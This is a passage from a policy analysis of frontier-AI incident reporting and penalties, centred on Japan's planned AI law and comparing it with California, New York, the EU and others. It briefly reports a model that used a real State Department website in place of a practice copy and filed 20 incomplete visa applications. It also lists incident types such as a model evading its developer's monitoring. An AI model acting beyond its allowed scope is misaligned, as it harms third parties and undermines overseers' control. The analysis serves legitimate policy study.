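Many of those organisations presumably reported to be safe, since the law could punish them for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily. AI developers would have the same incentive. But with so few companies covered, officials could answer a developer's question within hours and publish examples of what doesn't need to be reported.

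Regulators can also collect reports and do little with them. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of banks' suspicious activity reports. Investigators may have used other reports without contacting the bank, but a bank that hears nothing back has little reason to write its reports carefully. NASA has at least two analysts read each pilot's report and sends safety alerts based on these reports, so pilots can see what their reports are for.

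A recent case at Anthropic shows why near misses need lighter treatment than serious incidents. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Twenty urgent reports would have been excessive, but officials would want to know that a model had used a real website in place of a practice copy. Developers could list such events in their quarterly summaries, grouped by cause.

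### Making one report do for several governments

A large American developer could soon have to report the same incident to California, New York and the European Union, and later to Japan and Australia. The US federal government may also require reports. Hoefer reports that President Trump's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing the process. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

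California and New York have a partial solution to duplicate reporting. Either state can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then meets the state's duty, and one that breaks it also breaks the state's rule. New York, unlike California, requires the developer to send it a copy of the federal report at the same time, which takes almost no extra work and ensures that state officials can read what happened.

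This arrangement covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a report filed in Brussels or Tokyo would not count. Japan could go further and accept a report in the EU's or New York's required form, plus a page on the effects in Japan. The company would describe the incident once, and Japanese officials could still ask questions. Anthropic's proposal that countries also accept the same model evaluation is a bigger step, because officials would have to trust the tests as well as the paperwork.

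The Hiroshima AI Process report, which Anthropic wanted Japan to count, is a voluntary public questionnaire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2025. Its seven parts cover subjects such as how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. It could replace much of a safety framework but not an incident report, because it describes the company's general practices rather than what a particular model did on a particular occasion.

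Trade secrets need different treatment in public and confidential reports. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets, and details that would endanger security, from the documents they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is stricter than BSA's proposal to let companies withhold anything that might contain a trade secret, because readers can see that something is missing. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to ask for the full version. Japan should include that right, along with penalties for officials who leak what they read.

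Lawmakers can also keep costs down by defining an incident narrowly, either by setting a high threshold of harm or by listing a few dangerous events. California mostly set a high threshold, so its law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. It could instead have used a short list of events: a model enters an outside system without permission, someone steals a frontier model's weights, a model evades its developer's monitoring, or a model gives serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. Such a list would produce few reports, and developers would not have to estimate the damage before deciding whether to file a report.

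Definitions also need regular review. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but not of what counts as an incident. Pressure to widen that definition came from events rather than a scheduled review. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the hack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November the state published recommendations that included expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

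Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the focus on frontier developers is too narrow. They cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would be able to report such a worm. This is a good reason to collect reports from victims and security researchers, and both states already let the public report incidents. It is a weaker reason to place reporting duties on every small company that builds an agent, which would bring back the problem of too many trivial notifications.

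### What the reports might cost

Belfield gave no figures for the prediction that compliance would be a small part of development costs. The best-known official estimate concerns a different part of the EU's law. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI system, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, the first year would cost about €401,000 (roughly $460,000), or about 0.05% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

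Frontier developers would have to do more than that study assumed. The table gives a rough estimate for a developer that releases eight models a year. The staff times are illustrative assumptions.

| Work in one year | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| One revision of the safety framework | 1 |
| Eight release reports, at three months of one person's time each | 2 |
| Four summaries of internal risks, at three months each | 1 |
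| Twelve incident reports, at one month each | 1 |
| Legal review and answers to officials | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** |

If each staff-year costs $500,000, including overheads, the total is $4 million, or 0.4% of a $1 billion training run. If the true cost were five times as high, it would be 2%. For a $100 million training run, the level at which SB 1047 would have applied, these shares would be 4% and 20%. This supports California's decision to require fewer reports from developers with less revenue.

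The estimate leaves out testing and monitoring. If the law forces a developer to start doing these, they could cost far more than the writing. New York also charges large developers for the cost of its oversight office. If the office spent $5 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million.

Expert time may be a tighter limit than money. Eight staff-years matter little to a company with thousands of employees, but they matter more if they all come from a safety team of 40. Lawmakers can reduce the time this takes by asking for existing test results and logs instead of specially written essays.

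### Who reads the reports

A regulator could keep up with these reports with a staff of perhaps a dozen, far fewer than data protection requires. On the assumptions in the table, five developers would produce 65 scheduled documents a year. If an analyst spent two weeks on each, the work would occupy about three people. The developers would also file 60 incident reports a year, more than one a week, and the regulator would need someone on duty at weekends to read them.

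Finding the right dozen people is harder. They would need to judge whether a test could have detected the danger it was designed to find, read an agent's logs, and recognise when two companies were describing the same weakness. People with these skills can earn far more working for the developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter called for much more funding and staff for the AI Office in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

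Governments can borrow some of this expertise. California is setting up a system of independent organisations that assess models for safety, and a state register of AI auditors. Japan AISI already evaluates models, so it could read technical reports for the ministries and advise them on what to ask next. Outside experts would need conflict-of-interest rules, since developers are their most likely future employers.

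Security also takes money, because a collection of reports on how frontier models escape control would be useful to criminals and foreign spies. California lets only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries of internal risks. The regulator should also name one recipient, with a secure channel and a deputy, so that urgent warnings do not end up in a general inbox, as one from OpenAI did in Australia.

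### Employees who report

An employee might report an incident that their company hides. Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protection, along with outside evaluation, as a key way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

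Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform their directors every quarter. These duties cost little compared with writing a safety framework, and they give managers a chance to fix a problem before anyone reports it to the state.

The protection may not cover an engineer who maintains the company's servers and happens to discover a hidden break-in, although California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report violations. MultiState notes that New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections. In the EU, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The code's lead drafters also wanted the AI Office to have its own channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

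The five items in Japan's outline do not mention employees. Japan's general whistleblower law protects only reports about breaches of statutes on an official list, so the government would have to make sure the list included the amended AI Promotion Act. The protection should cover anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, because the person who notices an escaped agent may not be on the safety team.

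## What should be punished, and how severely?

A reporting duty changes a company's decision only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by hiding an incident. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which conduct to penalize and how large the penalty should be.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a company, that the penalty is F, and that p is the probability that the company will have to pay it. A company that cares only about its average profit will obey the rule if:

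p × F ≥ G

If the gain G is $5 million and the state catches one offender in ten, the penalty F has to be at least $50 million. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty has to be at least $100 million. For a given penalty, the lowest probability of punishment that deters is G ÷ F. A penalty smaller than the gain therefore can't deter such a company, even if the state catches every offender.

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue might gain $5 million by concealing an incident, a realistic amount given that the company takes in that much in a little over two hours. Japan's planned law would set a maximum fine of 100 million yen, or about $628,000, according to Faisal. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum, concealment would leave it almost $4.4 million better off.

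The EU can fine the same developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million. A fine that large outweighs a $5 million gain from breaking the rules if the company thinks its chance of paying the fine is more than about 1 in 120.

The EU's fine is probably less powerful than that result suggests. The company has to consider the fine it would actually receive, and if the European Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the necessary probability would rise to 8.3%. People may also ignore small risks. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, found much better evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters people than that long sentences do. Companies may calculate more carefully than individual offenders, but a manager who hides an incident may have left before the company is fined. Better detection is therefore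 worth paying for even where the maximum fine is very large.

### The maximum penalties

The table applies the same $5 million gain to the maximum fine under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan, planned amendment** | 100 million yen (about $628,000), according to Faisal | No probability is enough |
| **California, SB 53** | $1 million per violation | No probability is enough for one violation |
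| **New York, RAISE Act** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No probability is enough for one violation |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No probability is enough |
| **EU AI Act, developer with $20 billion in turnover** | 3% of turnover ($600 million) | 0.8% |
| **EU AI Act, developer with less than €500 million in turnover** | €15 million (about $17 million) | 29% |

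China's Interim Measures refer officials to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. Officials can also suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious.

Japan's officials knew how much the foreign laws differed, because they had given the working group the comparison from which 日本時事新聞 took its figures for the EU and California.

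California and New York both started with higher maximum penalties. The maximum in California's SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill changed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York made the same cut for first violations and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Hochul had pressed for the lower amounts, and the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King calls the result "modest". The new amounts were already public when Hochul signed the law in December 2025, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) shows.

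In the example, a $10 million fine deters a concealment worth $5 million to the company if the chance of punishment is at least 50%, and a $30 million fine does so at 17%. After the cuts, a single fine is too small to deter it even if the company is certain to pay. The legislators may have accepted this because the leading developers already did most of what the laws required, and a small fine may be enough for a company that mainly wants to know the rules.

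California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million.

A fine based on training cost would suit a new laboratory that has spent billions of dollars of investors' money but has hardly any sales, because a share of its turnover would be tiny. The EU covers such companies with a fixed maximum fine of €15 million, which applies to any company with less than €500 million in turnover. For a start-up earning €30 million a year, that is half its revenue. The Commission has to keep each fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late form, but an investor reading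 the law will notice the maximum before the proportionality requirement.

### What the sum leaves out

A company may lose more than it pays in fines. Uber, for example, agreed in 2018 to pay the American states $148 million over a data breach it had hidden. A jury later convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

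Bad publicity can cost more than any of the smaller fines. The law firm Steptoe lists lost goodwill among AI users as one of the risks of breaking California's law. If the scandal cost the $20 billion developer a thousandth of its yearly revenue, it would lose $20 million, about 32 times Japan's reported maximum. Only part of that loss deters concealment, because a company that reports an incident promptly may also get bad publicity. The deterrent is the extra loss it would suffer if people learned that it hid the facts. Naming companies publicly, which Faisal expects Japan's bill to allow, increases that extra loss.

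Small fines can add up when they are repeated. New York charges $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, according to the AI Law Wiki. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than the cost of one employee in the estimate of reporting costs above. If Japan could impose its reported maximum every day, the total would pass $5 million on the eighth day. Daily fines work well when a company refuses to hand over a document, because it can stop them by complying, but they don't suit a past lie that the company can no longer undo.

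An order to comply can take away part of what a company gained by breaking a rule. Suppose a developer saved $5 million by skipping a test, and officials then order it to run the test. It has to spend the money after all and gains only from the delay. But if it skipped the test to release a model a month before a rival, it keeps the customers it won that month.

Governments can also penalize a developer by excluding it from public contracts. If a developer makes $10 million a year in profit from these contracts, a two-year exclusion costs it $20 million. Exclusion gives a government little influence over a company that sells it nothing, and it hurts the ministries that were using the product, so it would be sensible to reserve it for serious or repeated deception.

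Personal criminal liability affects the people who make the decision, because a company can reimburse an employee's fine but can't serve their prison sentence. Prosecutors would have to show who knew what, which is difficult when twenty people have edited a report. If liability covered poor technical judgement, it would also make honest managers more cautious. It should be limited to conduct that people can easily recognise as wrong, such as knowingly signing a false report, destroying an agent's logs or defying an order.

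Combined with these consequences, Japan's reported fine might be a real deterrent. But the consequences are hard to predict, and a government does not control all of them. A company with a famous consumer product has more to fear from publicity than one that sells quietly to other businesses, even if their models are equally dangerous.

### Punishing the wrong company

High fines also frighten companies that try to obey. Officials may misread a technical log, or decide with hindsight that a developer should have recognised an incident a week earlier. If q is the probability that an honest company will have to pay a penalty, obeying the rule no longer guarantees safety, and Becker's condition becomes:

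(p − q) × F ≥ G

Suppose officials would fine 3% of companies that conceal an incident and 2% of companies that conceal nothing. Concealing an incident then raises the chance of a fine by one percentage point, so a $600 million fine deters concealment by an average of $6 million, only just more than the $5 million gain. An honest company would face an average fine of $12 million, three times the $4 million that a year's reporting might cost. It would have good reason to hire more lawyers, report every trivial event or avoid experiments that could go wrong.

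With a $628,000 fine, the same risk of error would cost the honest company about $12,600. This is the best argument for Japan's low figure, if Faisal reports that figure correctly. But a government can protect honest companies without giving up deterrence if it lowers q by defining reportable events clearly and answering questions quickly.

Mental-state requirements also lower q. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, according to a California State Assembly analysis, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a developer that miscounted one answer in a staff survey, but not one that left out a failed test to reassure customers. The EU allows fines for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, so a careless mistake can be enough there.

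Scaling fines to the breach also helps. If a law imposed the maximum fine for every breach, a company that missed a deadline by a day would face no larger fine for staying silent for a year. In California, the amount depends on the violation's severity, as Morrison Foerster explains, and the Commission must consider a breach's seriousness and duration.

### Direct and indirect penalties

California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer as soon as it breaks the law. According to Morrison Foerster, the grounds are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. The EU can impose its maximum fine on a developer that breaches its duties, refuses to supply information, gives a misleading answer, or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. South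 Korea can impose its small fine for disobeying a corrective order, failing to tell users about AI, or failing to appoint a representative in the country.

Japan plans indirect penalties. A company with inadequate safeguards would be penalized only after a recommendation and an order. According to Kyodo's report of 11 November, the aim is to ensure that the government can act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

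Indirect penalties have advantages while the technology is changing quickly. Experts still disagree about which tests are good enough, so under a direct penalty for "inadequate testing", a company would have to guess how a court might judge its tests two years later. Under an indirect penalty, the company first receives an order specifying exactly what to do. Engineers can try new safeguards without fearing that a failure will lead straight to a fine, and a company that makes an honest mistake only has to fix it.

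Indirect penalties also need smaller fines. If a direct penalty has a 5% chance of being imposed, the fine must be $100 million to deter a company from seeking a $5 million gain. Once officials have issued an order, they will usually know whether the company obeyed. If the chance of punishment is close to 100%, a fine slightly above the $5 million cost of obeying should be enough. Japan could therefore set a maximum far below the EU's, although 100 million yen would still be too low for an expensive order.

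The main weakness appears when a company intends to obey eventually. Suppose a developer skips a test in January to release a model before a rival. Officials find out in April and recommend the test, and the company runs it in May. It pays nothing because it never disobeyed an order. In Becker's formula, the penalty for skipping the test is zero, so a higher chance of detection doesn't raise the expected penalty, and a careless company does best by waiting until officials ask.

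Japan has already had this problem with its privacy law. Since December 2020, a company that disobeys an order from the privacy regulator has faced a fine of up to 100 million yen, and the person responsible has faced up to a year in prison. Faisal reports the same maximum penalties for the AI bill. The match makes that report more plausible, since officials often borrow penalties from existing laws. But a business that stopped breaking the privacy rules after a recommendation had not disobeyed an order, so it could keep the money it had made by breaking them.

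Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Japan's government proposed fines for businesses that repeatedly committed serious violations. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* reports that the revised law makes businesses that illegally obtained or used personal data pay a penalty equal to their unlawful profit. The penalty applies only to serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, a limit that reflects business concerns. The same revision made it easier to use personal data for AI development. Relaxing a rule while strengthening the punishment for abusing it is a useful precedent for a government that wants to promote AI.

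Taking away the profit removes the reward for waiting, but it does not fully deter violations. A business that earns $5 million illegally and has a 50% chance of losing it is still $2.5 million ahead on average. To satisfy Becker's condition, the penalty would have to be $10 million, twice the profit. Profit is also harder to measure for a safety failure than for an illegal sale of data, because nobody knows exactly how much a developer earned by skipping a test.

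Direct penalties have a different weakness. If skipping a test is itself an offence, a company that later discovers it skipped one has a reason to hide the fact, because its incident report may amount to an admission of guilt.

How clearly a company can recognise a breach is a good guide to which kind of penalty to use. A developer knows whether it has sent an incident report and whether it has lied, so a direct penalty for failing to report or for lying creates little fear of experimenting. Officials also need direct penalties most in these cases, because they can't order a company to report something they have never heard of. Japan's bill should make clear that the state can immediately punish a failure to report.

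Whether safeguards are adequate is much harder to judge than whether a company filed a report, so in most cases it makes sense for the regulator to ask for a correction first and order one only if the company doesn't make it. Recklessness should be an exception. If a company's own testers warn that a model helps people break into hospital computer systems, and managers release it unchanged, the regulator should be able to penalize the company immediately, because it has already been warned.

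### Starting with persuasion

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the best-known defence of gradual enforcement. It describes a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Officials persuade and advise at the bottom, where most cases should end. The next levels are warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator can suspend or cancel a company's permission to operate.

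The theory starts from the fact that companies have different motives. Many want to obey and will fix a problem when an official explains it. If the official begins with a fine, they may become resentful, send every later question to a lawyer and stop sharing more than the law requires. Other companies calculate what they can get away with, and persuasion alone won't change their behavior. An official can't tell from outside which kind of company they are dealing with, but can find out without doing much harm by starting gently and escalating only if the company refuses to fix the problem.

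This should suit frontier AI because a regulator would deal with the same few companies every month. A developer that exploits an official's patience will need a sympathetic hearing from the regulator the next month.

In this account, persuasion works because both sides know what the regulator can do next. Japan's escalating penalties may be too weak for this. Suppose officials order a developer to withdraw a feature that earns $5 million a month. If the worst consequence is a single fine of $628,000, the company can defy the order and earn back the fine in about four days. The threat of prison may prevent such defiance if Japanese prosecutors can reach the person responsible. A fine that repeats or grows with the company's turnover would be more reliable.

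A company could also resist until the last moment before complying, and do the same with each new model. The law can discourage this by treating repeated failures more severely. For example, after a second similar failure within three years, officials could begin with an order instead of a recommendation. New York's higher maximum penalty for later violations follows the same idea, as did the privacy bill's focus on repeat offenders.

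Ayres and Braithwaite's gradual enforcement is less suitable when the first failure could be catastrophic. When a factory slightly exceeds a pollution limit, an inspector has time to make several visits. But if a model helps a terrorist group produce a biological weapon, escalating enforcement afterwards is too late for the victims. Gradual enforcement therefore depends on monitoring that finds small failures early.

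### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a state can reduce the penalty for companies that confess without encouraging more offences, by setting the reduced fine just below what a company that stays silent would pay on average.

Suppose a developer has broken a safety rule, officials have a 5% chance of discovering it, and the fine is $600 million. Staying silent costs the developer $30 million on average, so it won't confess if confessing brings the full fine. If the fine for confessing is $29 million, the developer does better by reporting. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about $29 million instead of $30 million, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

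When a company reports what happened, officials also avoid months of investigation and can warn others while there is still time to fix the weakness. The developer trades a small risk of a ruinous fine for a definite cost it can budget for.

Japan's reported maximum fine is $628,000, so by the same calculation a company that reports itself would have to pay less than 5 per cent of that, or $31,400. With a sum that small, it would be simpler to promise no fine for a prompt and complete report. Officials could still order repairs, and victims could still sue for their losses.

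Japan's competition law already makes such a promise. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins pays no surcharge. Cartel members have a special reason to hurry, because another member may confess first. An AI developer that hides an incident alone has no fellow conspirators to worry about, but its employees can report it. Steptoe notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a company that retaliates against them, and this protection makes it riskier for the company to rely on their silence.

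The promise of leniency needs conditions, or companies will abuse it. A developer might confess a trivial failure and leave out a serious one, so it should lose the reduced penalty if its report is deliberately incomplete. Leniency should also be unavailable to a company that reports after learning that officials are investigating, because by then it is only admitting what they were about to find.

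Companies that have already missed the deadline still need a reason to report. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told Australia. If the fine for reporting on day 29 were the same as the fine for never reporting, a company in that position would have nothing to gain by reporting. A discount on the fine that shrinks each day would give it a reason to report sooner. California's attorney general could seek a smaller fine for a late report because the amount depends on severity, but companies can rely on a discount only if officials publish it in advance.

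### When a recommendation takes too long

Suppose officials learn that a model is guiding attackers through the computer systems of several hospitals. Even if Japan's recommendation and order each took only three days, the attackers would have six days to continue.

An emergency power would let officials order a temporary safeguard immediately. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires officials to let a company explain itself before they issue such an order, but it allows them to act first when the public interest requires urgency. The AI law would therefore mainly need to specify when officials may skip the recommendation.

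A company can be willing to cooperate and still move too slowly. Matsushita announced a recall of old oil heaters in April 2005 after carbon monoxide leaks, but many remained in homes and another user died that November. Japan's economy ministry then issued an emergency order under product safety law that required the company to recall the heaters and warn their owners.

A government order to an AI developer can be less drastic than a recall. It might require the developer to block one kind of request, disconnect an agent from the internet, suspend accounts that attackers are using or warn victims. Blocking one kind of request may inconvenience honest security researchers, but it leaves the model available to everyone else.

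Officials will sometimes be wrong, especially when they have only a few hours to decide. They should have to state the danger in writing and choose the narrowest measure likely to contain it. Their order could expire after seven days unless officials confirm it with better evidence, and the company should be able to ask a court for a quick review. A mistaken order would then disrupt the company's business for days instead of months.

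The penalty for ignoring an emergency order also has to exceed what the company would lose by obeying. If the order restricts a feature that earns $2 million a day, a single fine of $628,000 is less than the feature earns in eight hours. A daily fine above $2 million would remove the financial reason to keep the feature running while the company disputes the order.

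## Can a country enforce the law against foreign developers without losing their models?

A daily fine works only if officials can collect it, and most of the companies Japan wants to regulate are based abroad. Faisal writes that the planned rules would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. If Japan cannot enforce the law against these companies, the law will have little effect on the strongest models in use there, but if Japan enforces it harshly, they may withhold some products. Kyodo reported in November 2026 that the government still had to work out how to protect Japanese users if it regulated American model developers.

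### The burden on domestic developers

In December 2024, before Japan passed the AI Promotion Act, Jiji Press reported that the government's experts wanted a law letting officials ask both domestic and foreign businesses for information. The Act let officials request information but not compel businesses to provide it. In June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council called for stronger enforcement to keep competition fair.

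Suppose a Japanese developer and a foreign rival sell similar models, and the law requires each to spend $4 million a year on reports. The Japanese company pays because officials can visit its office. The foreign company ignores the law, saves the money and keeps its engineers on product work. Customers compare only price and quality, so the law pushes them towards the company officials know less about. A member of Japan's working group gave a similar warning in October, and SB Intuitions made the same point in November.

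The size of this problem depends on the law's threshold for covering a model. If the law covers only the world's most capable models, few Japanese developers will have duties at first, and the burden on them will be small. The burden will grow as they catch up with the leaders, which is when the government would least want to hold them back.

According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's outline bases coverage partly on use in Japan so that a company can recognise that it has a legal duty there. This helps foreign companies that want to comply but gives officials no means of dealing with those that don't. 日本時事新聞 listed how to deal with them among the questions left for later meetings.

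### What officials can do to a company abroad

Japan can easily write laws that cover foreign companies. Since April 2022, its privacy regulator has been able to demand reports from companies abroad and issue orders to them, with penalties for disobedience. But Japanese officials cannot inspect an office in San Francisco without American consent, and it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no money in Japan.

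Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows how little a large fine can achieve. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU. Several other European authorities had already fined Clearview, but the Dutch regulator said the company did not seem to have changed its conduct. The regulator then began considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

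Japan is in a better position with the leading American developers. The Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the working group's hearing, and Google has had staff in Tokyo for many years. These companies have customers, employees and reputations to protect in Japan. But a local sales office may not hold the safety records, so the law should place the reporting duty on the parent company that trains the model.

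**A local representative** gives officials someone to send an order to. The EU requires most foreign developers of foundation models to appoint one, who must keep the technical documents for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. Japan's company law already requires foreign companies that do continuous business there to register a representative. In 2022 the government asked 48 foreign technology companies to comply, and later asked a court to penalize seven that had not. Appointing a representative costs a large developer very little, but the representative may be a small law firm with no access to the model and no assets officials could seize.

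**Conditions on government purchasing** need no enforcement abroad. A ministry can refuse to buy a model unless its developer has appointed a representative and filed its reports. The condition can also cover Japanese contractors that build services on the model, so a developer with no office in Japan would lose those sales too. But a developer that sells mainly to consumers can ignore the condition.

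**Public naming** works against foreign developers because they have customers in Japan. A bank would hesitate to use a model whose developer had defied a safety order. Since 2021, Japan's telecommunications law has allowed the government to name foreign operators that break it. Naming is much less useful against a company that ordinary customers have never heard of, and it could alert criminals to a model with weak safeguards.

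**Orders to other companies** can restrict a developer that won't answer the government. Officials might tell an app store to remove its app, a cloud company to stop hosting its model in Japan, or a card company to stop processing its payments. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. People could still download the weights of DeepSeek's open models.

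These orders also affect honest users, so they need a clear legal basis. In 2018, Japan's government encouraged internet providers to block three websites that carried pirated manga. Critics argued that blocking would violate the constitutional right to secrecy of communications, and an expert panel failed to agree on a law to permit it. An order to an app store avoids some of that difficulty because the store does not have to inspect internet traffic.

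**Cooperation with the home regulator** could give Japan information it can't obtain alone. If California or the AI Office already had an incident report, it could warn Japan. This requires a law that permits sharing and a home regulator with power over the company. Japan and the United States agreed in October 2025 that Japan AISI would work with its American counterpart, but the American body relies mainly on voluntary agreements with developers.

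| Tool | Company with no local office | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Local representative** | Useful if the company wants to stay in the market | Little use if the developer is anonymous or has stopped supporting the model |
| **Government purchasing** | Works through contractors | Works for public bodies and their contractors |
| **Public naming** | Works if customers know and care about the company | Can warn businesses, but may also attract attackers |
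| **Orders to app stores, hosts and payment companies** | The strongest tool, especially against paid services | Can stop public services, but not private copies |
| **Home regulator** | Works if that regulator has powers and agrees to help | Works only before release, or against the original developer |

A refusal to cooperate need not lead to a ban. In February 2025, shortly after appointing a local representative, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation. The app returned in April. South Korea had leverage because DeepSeek wanted Korean users. Nobody has such leverage over someone who has already copied an open-weight model.

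### What Europe has had to wait for

European governments have tested how much regulation developers will accept. GovAI studied model releases and attributed delays in the EU mainly to data protection law, not the AI Act. Companies have raised different complaints about different laws, depending on the product.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard chatbot** | Opened in July 2023, 114 days after the United States and Britain | Data protection |
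| **Meta's AI assistant** | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection |
| **Apple Intelligence on iPhones** | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the United States | Competition law |
| **Llama 3.2 models that process images** | In September 2024, Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU | Regulatory uncertainty, chiefly over personal data |

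Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Google for more information about Bard and asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors, and argued that this could weaken users' privacy and security. Apple also wanted the EU to change the law, so its explanation was part of a political argument.

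European data protection law can prevent a developer from using the data it wants, and the Digital Markets Act can make a company redesign its product. A company that only has to describe its safety tests has less reason to keep a model out of a country. A Japanese order to change a model's safeguards would be more like these European requirements, because engineers might have to build and maintain a separate version for Japan.

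Meta's licence also shows that withholding a model may hurt downstream companies most. The licence stopped European developers from building on the Llama models, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. A European start-up therefore couldn't build on models that its American competitors could still use.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The harm from suddenly losing a model is hard to measure because it rarely happens. Italy provided a test on 1 April 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned near the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to them.

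Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians' chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, which is about half the average chance of 2.4%.

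That halving applies only to finished releases, which are rare, over two business days. The researchers found no significant change in total activity, and no significant fall in releases over the next three business days.

The same economists later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured how activity in Italy changed from 27–30 March to 3–6 April, then subtracted the change in the other three countries to remove influences that all four shared, such as the approach of Easter.

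The study found no significant overall effect of the ban on output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points in that share. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the data are hard to reconcile with a relative fall of more than about 4% in the share of active users.

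The effect differed between programmers. Those with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as wrong, or it may have distracted them. Experienced users did slightly worse at routine work such as resolving reported software problems, although the evidence for this was weaker.

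To check whether something else could explain the results, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern.

The study is less reassuring for a government considering a ban than it looks, because it covers only four working days of a ban that lasted about four weeks, and many Italians had other tools to turn to. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

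Businesses also depend on models much more than they did in April 2023. A company that has built its customer service on one developer's model may need weeks to switch to another, test it and correct its mistakes. The Italian study cannot be used to estimate the cost of such a switch, but it suggests that competition between developers reduces the harm, since a country that loses one model can use the next best.

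### How much bargaining power a market has

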